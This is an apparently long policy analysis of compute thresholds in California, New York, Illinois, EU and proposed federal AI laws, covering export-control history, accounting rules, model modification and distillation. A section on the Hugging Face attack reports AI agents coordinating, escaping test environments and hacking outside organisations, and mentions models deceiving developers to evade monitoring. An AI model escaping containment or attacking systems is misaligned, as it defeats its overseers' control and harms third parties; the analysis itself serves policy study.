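According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier of AI development. The statute also gives preference to simple tests that developers can apply before training, which favours compute over capability.

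The instruction to follow the frontier also makes it easier for the department to recommend raising the number than lowering it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the leading models use about 10^27 operations. If so, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 has about a ninth of the leaders' compute, and the department could reasonably say that it is no longer at the frontier. To recommend 10^25, the department would have to argue that a model with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is still at the frontier. Better algorithms might make that true of a few models, but hardly of most. If models behind the frontier turn out to be dangerous, the findings in *California SB 53* (2025) leave them to future legislation.

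The department considered only submissions it received before 1 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state's other review came after the attack. Newsom asked four outside experts to advise on stronger AI safety laws, and the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published the resulting report on 18 November.

The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds details, such as cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold.

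The report does propose a new kind of compute limit. As Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Officials could set this quota when they needed it instead of asking the legislature for a figure in advance. Wiblin warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't avoid by relabelling their work.

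If California keeps 10^26 and attaches these duties to it, the number will matter much more than it does now. The governor's announcement refers to standards for all AI companies, while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the policies should cover as an open design choice for California. If the new duties apply only to companies that meet today's definition of a large frontier developer, a company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest planned model needs 1.05 × 10^26 operations could escape them by using 5 per cent less compute. It would then avoid independent evaluation, a tested shutdown plan and the research cap, which is much more than it would avoid under the present law.

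### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold for federal law. Its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, engage an independent evaluator, protect their models against theft and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. A federal agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. In a shorter statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic explains that it supported the state transparency laws but no longer considers transparency enough, because AI is advancing so fast.

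Anthropic bases the thresholds on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models" and gives no calculation. A rough one is possible with the estimate that developers need three times less compute each year for the same performance. From October 2023, when President Biden issued his order, to June 2026 is about 2.7 years, and

3^2.7 ≈ 19

A model trained with 10^25 operations in June 2026 would then perform about as well as one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 in October 2023. On this estimate, Anthropic's threshold is slightly looser than the original 10^26, although the number is ten times smaller. If the yearly gain were only twofold, the multiplier would be about 6.5, and the new threshold would be stricter than the old one, equivalent to 6.5 × 10^25 operations in October 2023.

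Because of its size tests, the proposal would also release some developers from duties and impose duties on others, as the three invented developers from the discussion of company size illustrate.

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly AI research spending | Duties under the state laws | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 × 10^25 | $3 billion | None | Yes |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Basic | No |
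| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | $700 million, or $1.3 billion with its group | Basic and heavier | Only if the group's spending counts |

The lower compute threshold brings in Alder, a large company whose models all stay below 10^26. Birch, the start-up, would have no duties under the proposal, whereas the states at least require it to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report. If the federal law overrode the state laws, the public would learn less about Birch's model than it does now.

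Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. It has since turned that proposal into a draft bill and given it to members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It is one of several competing proposals.

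### Sacks's objection

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists proposals including risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the same day to a threshold of 10^25.

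According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover developers of much weaker ones. The best-funded companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers can. The rules might therefore protect the leading companies, including Anthropic, from competition.

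This objection would be strong if the 10^25 threshold were the only test. If 10^26 operations cost $125 million, 10^25 cost about $12.5 million, which many start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's size tests, which EconoTimes does not mention, exempt the developers Sacks describes. A firm with $100 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would have no duties under the framework, however large its models were.

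Sacks would still be right if Congress adopted the compute threshold but dropped the size tests. Legislators do rewrite such clauses while bargaining over a bill, as California's did. He is also partly right about weaker models from large companies, because a covered developer's risk reports would have to include every model it offers to customers. But the burden for each weaker model would be fairly small, because the framework requires separate documentation (a system card) only if a model is materially more capable in one of the dangerous areas than the developer's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

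Sacks and Anthropic also judge the number by different standards. Sacks compares it with the largest models in use, which makes 10^25 look very low. Anthropic considers how much compute a dangerous model needs, and adds that it may make sense to introduce a capability threshold later because that amount may fall over time. Their disagreement is about whether the law should follow the leading companies or a fixed level of danger, which more accurate measurements of compute cannot settle.

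### The computer export limits of the 1990s

American officials faced the same choice for much longer with export controls on computers. During the 1990s the government measured computers by their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, whereas the AI laws count total operations. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to any of about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

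| Announced | Licence needed for civilian buyers above | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2-fold |

Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the export-control limit because ordinary computers kept getting faster. A limit that had once covered rare machines began to cover common ones, which other countries could buy elsewhere or assemble themselves. In 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer powerful enough to fall under the controls.

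Congress tightened the rules once during these years. In 1997, Americans learned that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American high-performance computers without licences. A defence act passed that November required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, even to a civilian buyer. If officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

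The same act slowed later revisions. The president could still raise the licensing limit, but before raising the 2,000 MTOPS notification limit he had to send Congress a justification and wait 180 days. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 26 per cent faster in 180 days, so a limit that was right when announced would be somewhat out of date when it took effect. In 2000, Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, in which computers would become about 8 per cent faster.

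From October 1995 to January 2002, the licensing limit rose 27-fold. Computers would have become about 18 times faster over the same period if their speed had doubled every 18 months. The limit therefore rose faster than computer speed, although the difference depends on the assumed rate of doubling.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised these decisions, finding that officials had not properly analysed how foreign armed forces could use the faster computers. The amount of computation needed for a given military task, such as simulating a nuclear explosion, doesn't rise when faster computers go on sale. The presidents had good evidence that the old limits were hard to enforce, but this didn't show that the computers were harmless.

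The auditors also concluded in December 2000 that limits on single machines were becoming ineffective, because a buyer could connect several smaller computers to do the work of a large one. Changing the MTOPS limit would not have solved that problem.

In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced the measure itself. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision calculations, which scientific and military simulations need. It multiplies the speed of ordinary processors by 0.3 and that of vector processors, which are designed to work on whole lists of numbers at once, by 0.9. The initial limit was 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second). A machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraFLOPS (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), and one with vector processors at about 0.83.

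The government replaced the measure nearly seven years after the 1999 increase. For the first two and a half years it adjusted the number instead, which was quicker and needed no agreement on a new formula.

### Why the AI thresholds have stayed where they are

Legal procedure explains part of the delay in the American states, where only a new statute can change the 10^26 threshold. According to Wiblin, a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. The governor could also call a special session, in which a simple majority is enough, but the law would then take effect about three months after the session ended.

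Even so, legislatures can move quickly when they want to. New York replaced its test for large developers in March 2026, only months after enacting the original law and before any of its duties applied. Procedure is even less of an obstacle in the EU, where the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new statute. President Clinton announced three increases to the computer export limits between July 1999 and August 2000, despite a 180-day wait.

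The best evidence for industry resistance is that California removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who SB 53 covers. After that, anyone who wanted a threshold below 10^26 needed a majority in the legislature, so the companies that lobbied against the bill did not have to defend the number. But industry resistance cannot explain why the Commission has kept its threshold at 10^25 if the main complaint is that it covers too many models, because most AI companies would presumably welcome a higher one.

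A shared number also lets a developer check one figure to know whether it is a frontier developer in all three states. If California alone lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25, a company with a model at 7 × 10^25 would have duties there but not in New York or Illinois. California's SB 53 encourages a shared number by requiring the Department of Technology to consider thresholds in international standards and to align its recommendation with any definition in federal law that is consistent with the statute's purposes.

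This is a fairly good explanation of why 10^26 spread from a revoked order to three states, but a weaker one of why no one has changed it since. Companies that operate in both Europe and America already face two thresholds, and a state that wanted a lower number could adopt the European one, as Anthropic has proposed for the whole country.

Federal legislation could change all the American numbers at once. Bullock discusses the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would give federal agencies broad power to make rules on audits and safety documents, and for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A court might decide that the override covers the state thresholds. Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers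 broadly, so Congress would be wise to say explicitly whether an agency may change a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that giving a regulator such a power solves the problem, because updating the criteria may also be difficult. The Commission's inaction supports their view. Its officials have the power, member states have asked them to use it, and the statute requires them to act when necessary, but they still have to decide what the number is for.

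### Loosening and tightening

Loosening the computer export controls was easier than tightening them. Presidents raised the licensing limit five times in two and a half years, while the one important tightening needed an act of Congress after a scandal. Exporters knew which sales a higher limit would allow and could lobby for it, but the people a lower limit might have protected had no comparable way of knowing that they might benefit.

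The AI laws have a similar early history. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in an analysis a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. President Trump removed the first threshold altogether when he revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. Nobody has yet lowered a compute threshold that was already law.

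The EU and the Commerce Department are exceptions. The EU has not raised its threshold despite the requests for an update, and the Commerce Department has tightened its limits on AI chip exports as well as relaxing them. The department can revise those limits by regulation and justify the changes on national security grounds, whereas the states would have to pass new laws.

The direction of a change can also be misleading when the technology is advancing. If a legislature leaves its threshold alone, drift extends the law to more developers, but the models just below the threshold also become more capable. Raising the threshold would correct the first problem and worsen the second.

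California will show whether a serious incident can lead to tighter limits on AI, as one did for computers in 1997. Its legislature returned on 7 December with the November recommendations to consider, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the recommendations. But according to Wiblin, when Becerra welcomed the report he mentioned the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, and left out the cap on compute for automated AI research.

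## Does the number still pick out the most capable models?

When President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no publicly known model had been trained with that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Since then, the largest training runs have grown, and developers have learned to build more capable models with less compute. A fixed threshold may therefore cover models that have become ordinary while missing some of the best ones.

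### Counting the models above each line

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, by Epoch's estimates. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed the threshold. CSIS, also using Epoch's data, counted only about eighteen for May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The CSIS count probably includes only models with a numerical estimate, whereas Epoch's also included models whose developers had published too little to support one.

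*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. At that pace, when the leading developer trains a model with 10^27 operations, a developer 20 months behind is training at 10^26 and one 40 months behind is training at 10^25. Thresholds fixed at 10^26 and 10^25 will therefore cover developers that have not gained any ground on the leader.

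Kumar and Manning assume the same kind of growth, and that compute will be split between large and small models as it was in the past. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both are 90 per cent ranges).

So far, the number of models known to exceed 10^26 is at the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast and well below the ten or so that Epoch projected by 2026. Secrecy may explain the difference, or developers may have found better uses for their compute than a few enormous training runs. A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 makes the second explanation more plausible.

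### Strong models below 10^26

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

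McCandlish did not give a total for any individual model or publish Anthropic's accounting method. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he clarified that the figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. California's threshold includes those stages too.

A developer can count the compute used for reinforcement learning in more than one way. The model first writes many attempts at a task, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. The developer then trains it on some of those attempts, which takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on a third of what the model wrote, the writing and the training take the same amount of compute. Suppose each takes 2 × 10^25 operations and the main run took 7 × 10^25. The total is 9 × 10^25 if the developer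 counts only the training, and 1.1 × 10^26 if it counts the writing as well. For a model this close to the threshold, whether it used less than 10^26 operations could depend on the counting method.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows for certain which models McCandlish meant. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If he is right, Anthropic's largest models are still above the threshold, but several that were among the best available when they came out are below it.

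The disclosure is partly against Anthropic's interest. AI companies usually keep their training totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this much puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He also expects that a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has proposed since June, would affect his company more than most others. But the statement also makes Anthropic look more efficient than its rivals and helps its case for the lower figure. Regulators have no independent way to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures.

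If McCandlish is right, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them and could leave them out of its legally required safety framework. It would still be a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations.

The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26, with periodic reviews. That would end the presumption of systemic risk for many ordinary models, but also for some very capable Claude models.

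David Sacks objects that the 10^25 threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models. That may be true of the largest models, but a model can now be among the most capable without being among the largest, so this comparison doesn't show that a model at 5 × 10^25 is weak.

### More compute and a weaker model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch estimated that it had probably taken less compute to train. OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model improved results more at the time than another very large main training run. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because post-training would eventually need large amounts of compute too, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

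OpenAI hasn't published a total for GPT-4.5. A calculation in *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an online discussion, assumes that OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second each. That gives

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

On these assumptions, GPT-4.5's compute was about three times the American threshold. Comparing it with GPT-5 shows that ranking models by compute can put the weaker one first. It doesn't show that the threshold missed GPT-5, which could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still been over it.

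OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as a common speed limit for the industry. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text after the main training run, before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave further evidence in his response to the proposal. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he compared, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

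| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 15.5 points while prediction error barely changed, and Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. This matters for compute thresholds because the scaling laws behind them relate compute to prediction error, which was a poor guide here to what the finished models could do.

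The American laws partly fix this problem by counting reinforcement learning in the total. If o3 needed as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main run, the total would include both. But even a complete count will rank a model too low if a small amount of reinforcement learning improves it a lot.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* suggests that the change affected the whole industry. The best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the acceleration roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, and developers were also using more compute in those years.

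### How quickly the required compute falls

Suppose reaching a certain level of capability took 10^26 operations in 2023. Three years later, it would take about 3.7 × 10^24 if the compute required fell threefold each year, and about 4.6 × 10^23 if it fell sixfold. Both are below the EU and American thresholds. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need nearly eight years for the original run, about three and a half months for the 3.7 × 10^24 run and about 13 days for the 4.6 × 10^23 run.

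DeepSeek's V3 offers a rough check against real models. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, as estimated from its parameter and token counts. That is a sixth of Epoch's figure for GPT-4, or a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year. V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 presumably fell faster than that. But DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of another of its models, and the total for V3 leaves out the compute used to train that model.

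Published rates run from about 3 to 60 partly because researchers hold different things constant. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, but their scores on the capability index rise from 130 to 133 to 140. A researcher who measures progress by the index would therefore calculate a much higher rate across these models than one who measures it by loss.

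Estimates of any one measure are also uncertain. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Some methods save more compute on large runs than on small ones, so a rate measured in small experiments may not hold at the frontier.

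Secrecy adds another error, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that it may be large. Outsiders who overestimate the compute used to train new models will underestimate how fast efficiency is improving. Suppose a new model matches the performance of one that took 10^26 operations to train two years earlier. If outsiders think the new model took 2.5 × 10^25, they calculate a fourfold reduction, or twofold a year. If it really took 6.25 × 10^24, the reduction was sixteenfold, or fourfold a year.

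Estimates of how much algorithms contribute to progress are just as sensitive. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to more compute and more spending on data. If we ignore data, measure progress on a logarithmic scale and assume that training compute grows fourfold a year, a 60 per cent share implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 4^(0.6/0.4), or 8, each year. An 80 per cent share implies 4^(0.8/0.2), or 256, far above the highest published estimate. If training compute only doubles each year, the same shares imply about 2.8 and 16.

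The same uncertainty affects a fixed ceiling on training compute. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored computers might soon be enough for dangerous models. The worry is reasonable, but the largest unmonitored cluster allowed under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 16 H100s, would still need about 50 years to perform even 10^25 operations. Efficiency must improve a hundredfold before a model that takes 10^26 operations today can fit under the treaty's ceiling of 10^24. That will take a little over four years if efficiency triples every year, or about two and a half if it rises sixfold every year, unless the treaty's proposed ban on algorithmic research slows it down.

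### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. The incident was an early test of what California's frontier AI law covered, as it was the first such state law in force.

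California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" and is separate from the 10^26 compute threshold. An incident can fall outside the law because of what happened, because the model is below the compute threshold, or both.

The definition covers four kinds of incident. National Law Review summarises them, and the statute adds the conditions in the middle column below.

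| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, its learned parameters, or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No reported harm near this scale |
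| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Open to argument |

The definition of harm therefore excluded the attack from the first three categories, regardless of how much compute the model had used. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives much the same explanation, describing the law as limited to deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The article omits the fourth category, which requires no actual injury. The agents' coordination might have qualified under that category if they had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially greater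 risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion implies that it did not think the attack met this test either.

According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But in the same report he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training data, and OpenAI has not published the total training compute for the models involved. If training them took fewer than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would have excluded the attack from the deception category. The definition of harm would have excluded it from the other categories either way.

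The evidence therefore suggests that the definition of harm is the main obstacle and that the compute threshold may be a second. A comparison with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports this. Its compute threshold was also 10^26, but it would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face attack fits that description much better. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

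Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not by itself have made the attack reportable, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. The November recommendations include wider reporting, according to CalMatters.

The compute threshold would matter much more if California required developers to report every serious loss of control over a frontier model but kept the present definition of that term. Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations in 2026. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have to report an escape by a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not the same escape by a model trained with 9 × 10^25, even if the second model were better at hacking.

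## Do developers keep training compute below the line?

A developer can lower a model's compute total by training it less or by improving it through work that the law doesn't count. The accounting rules determine how much work the developer can leave out, and the European rules are far more detailed than the American ones.

### What each law counts

The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training. A recital gives examples: pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission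 bases its enforcement on them.

The three American states share one short definition. It covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Kind of compute | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, New York and Illinois, for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
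| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a stronger model whose outputs the developer uses | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | Not counted | Not mentioned |

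The Commission requires developers to count the compute spent on data they discard. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. It may leave out the compute for an experiment that only taught its staff something. A study for the Commission's research service, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), also recommends counting compute unless a rule excludes it.

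Executive Order 14110 was vaguer than any of these laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether the order counted even the compute used for fine-tuning.

### One model with two totals

Suppose a company called Elm trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The main run takes

6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

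Some of the text came from an older Elm model with 200 billion parameters, which wrote 5 trillion tokens. Elm kept a tenth of them. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, writing this data took

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added 1.3 × 10^24.

| Elm's work | All compute that contributes to capability | Only compute that directly updates the model |
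|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | Left out |
| Total | 1.05 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25? | Yes | No |

The European Commission uses the broad method to decide whether a model passes 10^25, so Elm's model is presumed to pose systemic risk. It uses the narrow method for models outside the systemic-risk class.

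Some companies wanted the narrower count for the higher threshold too. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to leave out synthetic data. The stated reason is that developers rarely use a whole synthetic data set and can't isolate the compute behind the part they do use. Leaving it out would have put Elm below the threshold. The Commission kept synthetic data in the total, and under its rule on discarded samples Elm doesn't have to isolate the compute behind the part it uses.

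Under the final guidelines, Elm's total still depends on whether its synthetic data is public. Developers need not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public text. If Elm's 5 trillion synthetic tokens were public, its total would be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model.

Measurement error could also put Elm on either side of the threshold. The Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the true total were 1.05 × 10^25, an estimate of 8.1 × 10^24 would fall within that margin. Elm could not subtract 30 per cent from a figure it believed, and it has to document its assumptions. But an honest provider with incomplete records could easily produce an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation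 in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

### Training another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds whichever limit applies when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

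The rule protects the many European businesses that adapt existing models. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The Commission expects that few modifications today are large enough to meet the test.

The rule also leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company, Fir, adds 2 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, but Fir is not a provider because it added only 22 per cent of the original compute. The original developer's total is still 9 × 10^24, so neither company has systemic-risk duties for the finished model unless the Commission designates it. If the original developer had done the same training itself, or paid Fir to do it on its behalf, the extra compute would have put the model over the threshold.

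The AI Office had proposed to close this gap by adding the two totals together. Fir would then have had to assess and mitigate systemic risk if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original total. But if the original model had taken 9.95 × 10^24 operations, even a safety improvement needing only 10^23 would have triggered all of these duties for Fir. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* warns that companies might avoid minor safety modifications for this reason. The final rules on modification do not include the test.

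California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead of a fraction. As Pistillo and colleagues describe it, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That amount is close to the Commission's third for an original model at 10^26, but only 3 per cent for one at 10^27. For the larger model, the Commission's rule would let a company add 3.3 × 10^26 operations, over three times the American threshold of 10^26, before it became a provider. The Commission prefers a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. But a fraction also means that the permitted modification grows with the original, and a modification of 3 × 10^26 operations could teach a model a great deal.

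### Distillation

The rule on modification does not apply to distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the parent). Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the student takes 4 × 10^24, and generating the student's training data with the parent takes another 10^24. The student's EU total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private data but not the compute used to train the parent.

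Adding the parent's training compute would raise the student's total to 5.5 × 10^25. This would cover students that inherit dangerous abilities, but also a small phone model that learned only to summarise emails. If the parent had twenty students, all twenty would be above the threshold. A developer that used another company's model as the parent would often not know how much to add, since companies rarely publish the figure.

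Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. At the full factor of ten, the student above would count as 5 × 10^25. This factor is easier to apply than the parent's total, but it is an upper estimate. They acknowledge that such estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. A student that saved only half its compute would be counted at five times the correct figure.

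The Commission's exclusion is easier to defend if the parent is on the market and above 10^25, because its provider must already assess the risks. But that assessment covers the parent, while the student may have weaker safeguards and its developer may let anyone download it.

### Building on an existing model

A developer can also reuse a model's weights, which are its learned parameters. In model expansion, for example, the developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. The European Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a developer merges or starts from, so the earlier run stays in the total. The burden on the developer is mostly record-keeping, because it must know the history of every component.

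Even a complete history may understate the finished model's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train a comparable model from scratch, and they want regulators to allow for this. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations in total and saved a share s, the equivalent run from scratch would take

6 × 10^24 / (1 − s)

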